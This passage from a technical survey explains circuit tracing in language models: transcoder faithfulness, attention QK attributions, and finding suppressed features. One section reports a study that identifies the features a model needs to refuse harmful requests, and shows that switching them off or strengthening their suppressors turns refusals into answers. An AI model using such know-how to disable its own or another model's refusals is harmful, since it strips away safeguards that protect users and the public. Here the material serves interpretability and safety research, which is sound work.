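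Olah then made one list, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that activates on this list and produces all three 1s. The original layer has no such unit. The sparsity penalty favors the new feature because one active feature can replace three on the repeated list. More repetition and a stronger penalty both made such features more likely.

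For example, suppose the new feature's activation is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$, that it adds this amount to each of the first three outputs, and that no other feature is active. On the repeated list, the layer and the transcoder both return 1, 1 and 1. If the third number falls to 0.7, the layer returns 1, 1 and 0.7, but the transcoder returns 0.7 three times. A graph for the repeated list would show each output depending on all three inputs, although each of the layer's outputs depends on only one.

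Olah notes that such differences are limited because a transcoder has to reproduce the output of every layer separately. He compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same contents in memory after every step. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint, since a feature at one layer can directly predict the output of a later layer.

Lange and his co-authors tested this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* with a small network they built by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first layer detects the differences and the second combines them. Per-layer transcoders reproduced both steps. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features served as a lookup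 table, with four of them recognizing the four input combinations for which the answer is yes. A lookup table is unusually easy to learn here because the network has only 16 possible inputs, and the researchers concede that one may not be feasible for computations in real language models.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also gave different explanations of how a real model, Gemma 2 2B, continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software license with "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for words about selling. In the graph from a cross-layer transcoder, "sell" comes mostly from features in the first layers that recognize particular tokens, as if the model had memorized the text.

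The researchers then found that the verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" in the license and had a similar effect on a made-up license. The original model therefore seems to use something missing from the cross-layer graph. A commenter objected that this cross-layer transcoder might just have missed one feature, and the researchers accept that its graph could still be right about memorization.

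One can look for such differences by comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the layer it replaces. In Olah's toy model, penalizing differences between the two Jacobians removed the memorizing feature but left some of the other features slightly distorted.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of public transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace in Gemma 3 4B. Most of the agreement came from features that closely match a single neuron. In the later layers, a small set of the most active neurons, which needs no training, matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did. Edges through features that do not closely match a single neuron may therefore be less trustworthy.

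However, Olah argues that even a good transcoder should not match the Jacobian perfectly. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian includes small effects from those other things, which a good transcoder should leave out. The comparison on Gemma doesn't distinguish this harmless mismatch from a wrong mechanism, so it is a reason for caution about particular features but doesn't prove them unfaithful.

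### Testing against a circuit found by other means

Goodfire checked the method on a behaviour that researchers had already partly reverse-engineered in GPT-2 Small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues had found MLP neurons that together raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

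Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and computed a graph for this one prompt. For each of the ten most likely completions, the researchers took the 16 features with the strongest edges. They then ran the prompt with about 100 different starting years and calculated which years each feature promoted.

The most influential features favoured larger numbers. One was active just before the later year in passages full of dates, even when that year was in Roman numerals. But some features affected surprisingly few starting years. One had an effect only for years between 06 and 14, and another only for 11. Several others had no obvious connection to the task. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, and its most typical contexts were pairs of opposites such as "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of five. A feature that ranked 14th out of 137 promoted small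 numbers, which works against the correct answer.

The strongest feature also favoured years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Goodfire calls the mismatch between this pattern and the feature's typical texts unclear, but part of it follows from how a feature's effect is calculated. The effect on each year is the feature's activation times a fixed number for that year, so a different starting year can strengthen or weaken the whole effect but can't change which years the feature favours. The cut-off can therefore move with the starting year only if several features are active for different starting years, and one would expect to find the narrow features in such a mechanism.

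The replication is a partial confirmation. The graph led to relevant features without the 2023 study's long series of experiments, but it also included features that may be distractions. Goodfire suggests combining graphs for several prompts might remove them. The comparison is also uneven, because the earlier study averaged over many prompts and could have missed features that matter only near 11. Goodfire selected the published features by hand and compared them by the years they promote, which doesn't show how much each feature matters in GPT-2.

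### Objections from selection, non-uniqueness and simplification

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their published cases are a biased sample of successes, and present them as existence proofs. One well-tested example can establish a claim such as "Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme word before writing the line", but these cases don't show how often models plan or how they usually add numbers.

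Selection also makes the method itself hard to evaluate. Readers can't tell from the one-quarter figure how many graphs with an equally clear story failed when tested. Later studies that report results for whole sets of prompts are more informative. For example, Birardi and Paulo's swaps worked for most pairs of states but few pairs of paintings and painters.

Another objection is that several explanations may fit the same evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and for a given part, there were several consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons. The researchers also took two candidate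 algorithms and searched the network for places that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both, in more than one place.

This is a serious problem for circuit tracing, which relies on interventions to choose among explanations. It applies a little differently there, because the full graph is fixed once a researcher has chosen a transcoder and a prompt. But the problem returns when the transcoder changes. Two training runs can produce mostly different features, and the two graphs for the MIT license suggest different explanations of the same word.

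Méloux and colleagues also ask whether explanations need to be unique. Two explanations may be equally good if both help us predict or change a model's behaviour and that is all we want to do. But choosing between them matters a great deal if we want to find out which steps the model took, for example whether it reasoned or recalled a memorized answer.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the most important features appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature would, which suggests that the circuits share a core. This is only moderately reassuring, since a random feature is a low standard and different prompts should have somewhat different graphs anyway.

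*CircuitSteer* (2026), which uses circuits of autoencoder features to steer a model, found circuits in Gemma 2 2B from two random draws of examples. Of all the edges in either circuit, 77% were in both for toxic text and 58% for sycophancy. Two circuits of 100 edges each would then share about 87 and 73 edges. The steering vectors built from the circuits were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, because they average over many features. So the circuits were more stable as a basis for changing the model's behaviour than as a description of how it works.

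A procedure can also be designed for stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites another 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, in which circuits found by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients varied substantially between runs on the same data. Its own method is meant to withstand small changes to the dataset. On 100 classes of images, its circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 0.97 on average, by the same kind of measure. Stability rules out chance as an explanation but not systematic error, such as a transcoder always merging two steps into one.

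The third objection is that the published diagrams, with only a handful of boxes, are much simpler than the graphs they summarize. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams highly distilled and subjective, and publish the interactive graphs so that readers can look for what the diagrams leave out.

Simplification is probably worst where it is hardest to detect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that in areas less orderly than addition, broad labels such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request" group features from different layers that have distinct roles.

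A simplified diagram can still be right about the parts it includes. The Dallas experiments are good evidence that a "Texas" step contributes to the answer. Claiming that this step is how the model finds the answer would also require evidence that little else contributes, and the shortcut in the same graph is evidence against that.

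## Explaining where attention looks

An attribution graph can leave out the most important step even when all its edges are correct. This happens when the answer depends on which earlier words the attention heads attend to, because the method freezes the attention patterns.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) points out that the graph for this prompt has a strong edge directly from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the output. The graph shows that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word rather than another. The graph for the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War has the same gap. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and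 the graph shows "B" features on the letter B raising the output "B", but not why the model attended to B rather than A or C.

This happens because an edge between two positions is multiplied by the attention weight. Suppose each letter's features would add 10 to that letter's logit if a head gave the letter all its attention. If the head gives B a weight of 0.9 and the other two letters 0.05 each, the edges are 9, 0.5 and 0.5. The model's knowledge of the war affects the edges through these weights, which the graph treats as constants. Each edge also sums the effects of all heads, so a reader can't tell which heads to examine.

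Kamath and colleagues extend the procedure to fill both gaps:

1. Train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, and build a graph of their features with edges between adjacent layers.
2. For an edge that crosses positions, compute how much each attention head contributes to it. These contributions are the edge's head loadings.
3. For the heads with the largest loadings, split the attention score between the two positions into contributions from pairs of features. These are the QK attributions.
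4. Change the most important features only where the selected heads compute their scores, and check whether the attention patterns and the answer change.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before a head assigns attention weights, it computes a score for each pair of positions. For the position $q$ that is attending (the query) and a position $k$ that it might attend to (the key), the score is

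$$s(q,k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

This is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two residual stream vectors when the other stays fixed. The autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of active features plus a bias $b$ and an error $e$, so that $x_q = \sum_i a_i^q v_i + b + e_q$, and similarly for $x_k$. Multiplying out gives

$$s(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i^q a_j^k\, v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j + \sum_i a_i^q v_i^\top W_{QK}(b+e_k) + \sum_j a_j^k (b+e_q)^\top W_{QK} v_j + (b+e_q)^\top W_{QK}(b+e_k).$$

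The first sum contains one term for every pair of active features. If the query feature has an activation of 2, the key feature has an activation of 3, and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing, so the method lists pairs rather than single features. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and examine the largest.

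The terms add up exactly to the score, but if the model normalizes the vectors first, the feature vectors need the same scaling. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the score depend on the distance between the tokens, and the features don't contain that information.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

Head loadings are hard to compute in a transcoder graph because its edges can span many layers, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. With 12 heads per layer plus the residual stream, 10 layers give $13^{10}$ paths, about 138 billion, before counting the positions a path can pass through. A backward pass gives only the sum over all these paths. Cross-layer transcoders don't help, since their features still act on distant layers through the same heads.

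Kamath and colleagues describe three ways to limit every path to a single head:

- **Multi-token transcoders** replace an attention layer with features that travel between positions along fixed mixtures of the heads' attention patterns.
- **Autoencoders on attention outputs** add a set of nodes after every attention layer, alongside the transcoder features.
- **Autoencoders on the residual stream** describe the whole vector at every layer, so each edge covers only one layer.

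They chose the third option because reconstruction errors built up across layers in the other two until error nodes dominated the graphs. Its drawback is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they are gradient estimates that may hold only for the prompt being studied. An ordinary transcoder graph is therefore still better for questions about arithmetic within one position.

An edge between features in adjacent layers has a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is

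$$\sum_{h} a_s a_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_s\right) \alpha^h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their decoder vectors, and $\alpha^h(p_s, p_t)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives the source's position when attending from the target's. Each term of the sum is one head's loading. If $a_s = 2$, $a_t = 1$ and the factor in brackets is 3 for two heads, a head with an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 4.8 and a head with a weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.6. Several heads in one layer can still share an edge.

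### Names, opposites and multiple choice

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. Their QK attributions suggested that they follow two overlapping rules, attending to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. The second rule requires "Sally" to carry the information that it is an aunt's name. Another set of heads provides this by attending from first names to the titles just before them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

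To test this, the researchers scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only in the selected heads' keys. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. The information the heads could copy from "Sally" was unchanged, so the effect must have come from a change in where they attended.

They had to steer roughly 3–10% of all the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers start attending in its place. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. The experiment supports the explanation for the heads as a group, but provides little evidence about any one of them.

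This account is still simplified. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", two kinds of feature pair contribute independently to the attention scores. "Mary" features at the query match "token after Mary" features at the key, and "name of aunt/uncle" features at the query match the same features at the key. Pairs that mix the two kinds contribute little.

The original graph for the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) had edges from "small" features to "large" features, but it didn't show what turned one into the other. Lindsey and colleagues had guessed that some heads invert meanings. The head loadings did point to a limited group of heads, and the QK attributions involved "opposite" features at the query and "adjective" features at the key. Suppressing the "opposite" features at the query made "grand" much less likely, and the model began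 to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features at the key had a similar but smaller effect.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to content that carries a "correct answer" feature. They do this to some extent whatever the query is, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in some runs they also added those features to the tokens of option A or C. They report that the results supported the mechanism. But this doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The graph suggests that features for 1945 combine with features for the end of the war in the question, but error nodes hide the rest of the computation.

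### Checking whether a statement is true

Using QK attributions, the researchers also found a mechanism they had not expected. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the one in the question, as they had assumed.

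In both graphs, the features behind the answer got strong input from the "banana" token, so the answers differed because of which attention heads carried that input. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and its output leads to "Yes". Another group attends when they clash, and its output leads to "No". Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one at the query made the first group attend less and the second more, and the answer changed to "No".

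The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", features for numbers five apart interact with the "5", which raises the scores of the first group of heads and lowers those of the second. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses both effects. An ordinary transcoder graph could not show this, because its edges add up the contributions of both groups.

### What the scores leave out

QK attributions explain a position's attention score, but the attention it gets also depends on the scores of the other positions. A position with a score of 3 gets 91% of the attention if the two other positions have scores of 0, but 33% if they also have scores of 3, even though the same feature pairs produce its score in both cases.

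The method can compute attributions, including negative ones, for the other positions, but a researcher has to look through them by hand because Kamath and colleagues had no way to find important inhibitory effects automatically. They also ignored word order in the Aunt Sally example, although if a prompt mentioned two aunts, the model would presumably have to favour the more recent one.

Nearly a year later, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) still reports that its analysis cannot detect competition between positions. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score, and attributions for a single pair of tokens would not reveal the rule.

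*HeadVis*, a tool for studying an attention head across many texts, shows how much a head's role on one prompt can mislead. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, already known to the researchers for tracking line width, also links the pieces of years and of long words. For years such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776", QK attributions correctly pair the two pieces. But they did not reveal that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which the researchers found only by testing every year.

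The head that selects multiple-choice answers has a broader function. None of the texts that activate it most strongly are multiple-choice questions. In other contexts, different features play the same two roles, with key features representing relevant content and query features representing an upcoming mention of it. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour but aren't fully convinced.

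Feature pairs can explain attention that looks senseless from the words alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The top pair was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature that an earlier head had placed on the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This fits their other evidence that the head responds to places that don't belong together.

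### Replacing the attention layers

MLPs have transcoders, but attention has no equally satisfactory replacement. Anthropic's interpretability team first tried to train a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate a real one. *Progress on Attention*, an informal update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports some interpretable heads but also training problems that the team couldn't solve.

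Multi-token transcoders worked better. The team trained them with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many features had clear attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They take this as moderate evidence that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads, which would also help explain why Kamath and colleagues had to steer so many heads. Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example of a behaviour spread this way in a real language model.

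Jermyn and colleagues added autoencoders on attention outputs to a cross-layer transcoder graph, but this was less useful than they had expected because readers could often guess the new nodes from the old graph. Neither these autoencoders nor multi-token transcoders explain attention patterns, since both take the patterns from the original model.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces an attention layer with many small units and learns its own attention patterns. Groups of units share a QK circuit. He and colleagues found cleaner and finer-grained versions of known behaviours, such as copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the 2025 version of the paper, they combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model to produce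 a graph of this copying behaviour, but the model was too limited to show much else.

By April 2026, Neuronpedia could compute graphs with both transcoder and Lorsa nodes for a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. For each Lorsa node, the interface lists the features and feature pairs that contribute most to its attention. These lists explain the attention of the Lorsa unit, which may not form its pattern in the same way as the original heads.

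Luger and colleagues also object that in multi-token transcoders, attention-output autoencoders and Lorsa, each learned feature can add only one direction to the residual stream. Representing a head that copies any word it attends to therefore takes many features, although a person would describe the head as doing one thing.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) leaves the attention layers in place and looks for small subspaces in which queries and keys match. In language models, it identified interpretable subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, which links related items in a text.

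A researcher can also change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add an on-off gate for every pair of tokens in every head, then train the model to keep as few gates open as possible without letting its prediction loss rise above a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections while its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

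Cross-layer transcoders were trained on the sparse and the original GPT-2, and ten pruned graphs were compared. Each head's contribution to an edge was measured by recomputing the edge with that head blocked and taking the difference, which avoids listing paths. Accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model and 16.1 times fewer pairs of key and query positions. The time per graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

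For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the retrained model accounted for 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys of these five heads, which broadly matches Kamath and colleagues' account of opposites. But a graph of the retrained model is only indirect evidence about the original, which is the one people use.

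## Finding features that were suppressed

A model's answer can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. An attribution graph omits such a feature because each edge is the source's activation times a weight, so all of the feature's outgoing edges are zero. Because pruning ignores signs, it can also remove an active feature that inhibits others, but an inactive feature is absent even before pruning.

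Suppose the worked example also has a feature D, which gets 1.0 from X2 and −3.0 from A (A's activation of 2 times a weight of −1.5). Its preactivation is −2.0, so D is inactive and the graph doesn't change. Setting A to zero leaves D with only the 1.0 from X2, so D's activation becomes 1, it adds −2 to the output, and Y falls from 5 to −1. A researcher using the graph would predict that Y falls only to 1.

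A adds 4 to Y along the paths in the graph, but removing A lowers Y by 6 because A was also keeping D inactive. A smaller reduction would not reveal this if A's activation stayed above about 0.67, because D stays inactive in that range and the graph's predictions are exact.

A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt drives it, or because the prompt does drive it but other features hold it below its threshold (Swain and Dutta, 2026, *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*). Its activation is zero either way. Since almost all features are inactive on any given token, it is hard to find the few that were suppressed.

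### How Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to say it doesn't know

Lindsey and colleagues encountered suppression while studying how the model handles questions about unfamiliar people. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with an invented name, the model continues with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because such a sentence usually ends with a sport. When a user asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. Fine-tuning trains the model to avoid guessing when acting as an assistant, so the researchers looked for a circuit that prevents guessing.

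In the attribution graph for the first token of the apology, features related to sports push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information. They get direct input from features that are active on almost any chat prompt, so they seem to be on by default. "Unknown name" features, which get input from the tokens of the name and a general feature for first names, also promote them.

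If the model declines by default, something must suppress that default before it can answer. The researchers guessed that features for familiar people and topics do this, and tested the guess by asking the same question about Michael Jordan, which the model answers with "Basketball". An attribution graph contains only active features, so tracing back from that answer would not have shown the suppressed ones. The researchers therefore started from the "can't answer" features they already knew from the Batkin prompt. All of these were inactive or weaker than on that prompt. Features for Michael Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

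The same circuit may explain some hallucinations, in which a model makes up an answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher on the study, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, while none were active for Batson. The features active for Karpathy inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. On this account, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default "can't answer" response, and the model produced a plausible guess because it lacked the specific fact.

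The researchers tested the account by changing features on these prompts:

| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes answers with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Doesn't refuse |
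| Batson's paper | Activate "known answer" features | Hallucinates, more so with stronger activation |
| Karpathy's paper | Suppress "known answer" features | Eventually refuses, after strong suppression |

Most of the results fit the explanation, but the "unknown name" features should have produced a refusal and did not. As in other cases, the interventions had to be strong, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. The explanation is based on one hallucination, about Karpathy, and the model could make things up in other ways. Earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues gives the basic finding some independent support. They used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities that affect whether a model treats a question as one it can answer.

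Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin an admission such as "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. They then trained gates on all attention heads and MLP layers to find the components that matter for this decision, a median of 5.2% of the total. The components that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

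This seems to be the opposite order from Haiku, where declining is the default and recognizing a name turns that default off. The two findings are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the necessary information, where recognizing a name would matter less. Their units are also too coarse to reveal suppression, since a single MLP layer may contain both a "can't answer" feature and the features that inhibit it. When they amplified the abstaining parts a thousandfold, the models still wrongly preferred to answer about as often, so weak abstention signals can't be the whole explanation.

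### Searching among inactive features

Ameisen and colleagues expect comparisons between pairs of prompts to be central to many circuit analyses. Combined with tracing from an inactive feature, the procedure is:

1. Write a second prompt, as close as possible to the first, on which the missing behaviour does occur.
2. List the features that are active on the second prompt but inactive or weaker on the first.
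3. Add the relevant ones to the graph of the first prompt, with a backward pass from each to compute the edges into it.
4. Look for large negative edges, which identify the suppressors.
5. Suppress those in the original model, and check whether the feature and the behaviour come back.

In the worked example, the second prompt would keep X2 and replace X1 with a token that doesn't activate A. D is active on that prompt. A backward pass from D on the original prompt then gives 1.0 from X2 and −3.0 from A. This works because a preactivation is the sum of its inputs whether or not it reaches the threshold. Mazur and colleagues trace preactivations in their image model partly for this reason. D's outgoing edges on the original prompt are still zero, so the researcher has to intervene to find out whether D matters.

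This takes little computing. Two short prompts have a few thousand active features between them, and each feature added to the graph needs one backward pass. The main drawback is that the researcher must already suspect what was suppressed. Someone who looked only at the Karpathy answer would have no reason to write a prompt about an unknown person. The comparison also misses any feature suppressed on both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing inactive features by hand gives up some of the method's main benefit, the ability to explore a graph without a hypothesis.

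The list from step 2 can also be long and mostly irrelevant, as it was when Friedman and Song compared graphs before and after editing a fact. Even in one unedited model, two graphs of the same prompt can share few features if they trace different things. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traced how a model represents truthfulness and reasoning on the same prompts. The two graphs shared fewer than about 40 features per prompt at any layer. By the final layers, about 250 features appeared only in the truthfulness graph and about 460 only in the reasoning graph. A feature's absence from one graph is therefore weak evidence of suppression until a researcher finds negative edges into it.

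Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a search that needs no second prompt, but they report no results from it. It would switch off active features and collect the inactive features that are "one ablation away" from activating. In the example, switching off A would reveal D. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so switching them off one at a time in a 20-token prompt would take about 4,700 runs, each followed by a check of millions of inactive features. Many of the features that switched on would not affect the answer.

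The search would also miss features with more than one suppressor. If another feature also added −3.0 to D, D's preactivation would be −5.0, and switching off either suppressor would leave it at −2.0. Multiple suppressors are probably common, because transcoders often split one concept into several similar features. In the known-entity experiments, the researchers changed whole groups of features at once.

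### Scoring features by what holds them down

Swain and Dutta looked for suppressed features that a model needs in order to refuse harmful requests. They used per-layer transcoders for five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and about 86,000 prompts per model. To avoid testing every feature, they first kept those that were active more often and more strongly on refused requests than on harmless ones. For Qwen3-8B, this and a further ranking reduced 35,831 features to 50 in under a minute, using activations they had already recorded. They then switched off only these 50, one at a time, and scored each feature that turned at least one refusal into an answer:

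$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_{\alpha}(f)\cdot z_{\gamma}(f)\cdot \text{SC}(f).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream, which is meant to measure how strongly the prompt drives the feature, and $\gamma$ is the total negative input from active features. The $z$ means that each quantity is in standard deviations above or below the average feature. SC is the fraction of refusals that turn into answers when the feature is switched off.

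In each model, 78% to 100% of the candidates passed this test. The researchers also multiplied the activations of each feature's suppressors by eight, without changing the prompt. The feature's own activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into answers. Scaling random features from the same layers by the same factor lowered the activation by 6% and changed 5% of refusals. This is good evidence that the negative edges have a real effect in the original model. Weakening the suppressors on requests the model had answered rarely restored a refusal, which Swain and Dutta take as a sign that refusals depend on several features.

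The score has two problems. First, $\alpha$ measures only the drive left after suppression, because the residual stream already includes what the suppressors wrote. For D, $\alpha$ is −2.0 and $\gamma$ is 3.0. Swain and Dutta call a feature suppressed only if $\alpha$ is positive, so they would not count D. The sum $\alpha + \gamma$ seems a better measure of drive, since it gives D's input without the suppression, which is 1.0. Second, a feature two standard deviations below average on both drive and suppression scores as high as one two above on both, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

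The method also still requires the researcher to start with a hypothesis, choose a behaviour and label thousands of responses. The filter finds only features that are active on at least some of the refused requests.

### A default "No" in Gemma 3 27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes another circuit that is active by default and that other features have to switch off. The researchers added a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It reported one in about 39% of trials with a vector and in none without.

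They first ranked transcoder features by how strongly each pushed the answer towards "No" rather than "Yes". Many of the top 200, which they call gates, were most active when there was no vector and grew weaker as the vector's strength increased. Resetting these features to their values without a vector cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" barely changed the rate. So the model said "Yes" mainly because the features for "No" had become less active. A graph traced back from "Yes" would probably emphasize the features that had little effect on detection.

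To find the suppressors, the researchers looked for features that grew stronger with the steering vector and whose decoder vectors pointed against the encoder vectors of the gates. They found hundreds of thousands. Resetting all of the suppressors of the most important gate roughly doubled its activation, but resetting just the top-ranked ones lowered detection only modestly. Searching for features one ablation away from activating would be of little use here, because so many features each contribute a little of the suppression.

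The comparison was unusually clean because the prompt stayed the same and only the vector changed. Researchers can make such a comparison only when they create the condition they want to study. The gates' pattern was much weaker in the base model, before fine-tuning. This result resembles the account of Haiku, in which fine-tuning teaches the model to decline instead of guessing.

### Why filtering by co-activation hides inhibition

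It might seem easier to ignore individual prompts and look for strong negative weights between features. These weights are the same on every prompt, but with millions of features, many large ones connect features that are never active on the same text and so have no effect. Researchers call these interference weights. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often the two are active together:

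$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a dataset. If A always keeps D off, then on every token at least one of their activations is zero, so the average of their product is zero. The filtered weight is then also zero, even though the direct weight is −1.5. By contrast, a direct weight of only 0.1 gives a filtered weight of 0.2 if the source is active at 2 whenever the target is active. The filter therefore removes perfect suppressors along with interference, and keeps an inhibitory weight only where the suppression sometimes fails.

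For addition, Ameisen and colleagues used a different filter, keeping all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums, whether or not they were active together. This filter could keep a weight like the one from A to D. But it works only for a subject narrow enough that a researcher can list its prompts.

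## Running circuit tracing on open models

Only Anthropic can trace Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model's weights are private. Other researchers work with open models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the circuit-tracer library and a web interface on Neuronpedia, so these researchers no longer have to write their own software. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic fellows, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the interface.

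### What circuit-tracer does

circuit-tracer covers every step of the procedure except training the transcoders. It takes one prompt and the names of a model and a transcoder set, both stored on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Earlier software for finding feature circuits also needed a dataset and an output score, and open-source work with it had not gone beyond models of 2 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues tested theirs on models of up to 14 billion.

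One function computes the graph, and another prunes it and writes the files for the interactive display. A third runs interventions. It takes a list of changes, each specifying a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new activation. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets the activation of feature 3829 to 5 at layer 8, position 3. The function returns the new logits and feature activations, and can also keep a change in place while the model generates a longer text.

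By default, this function uses iterative patching. For testing a graph, it is better to select constrained patching, which the library also offers.

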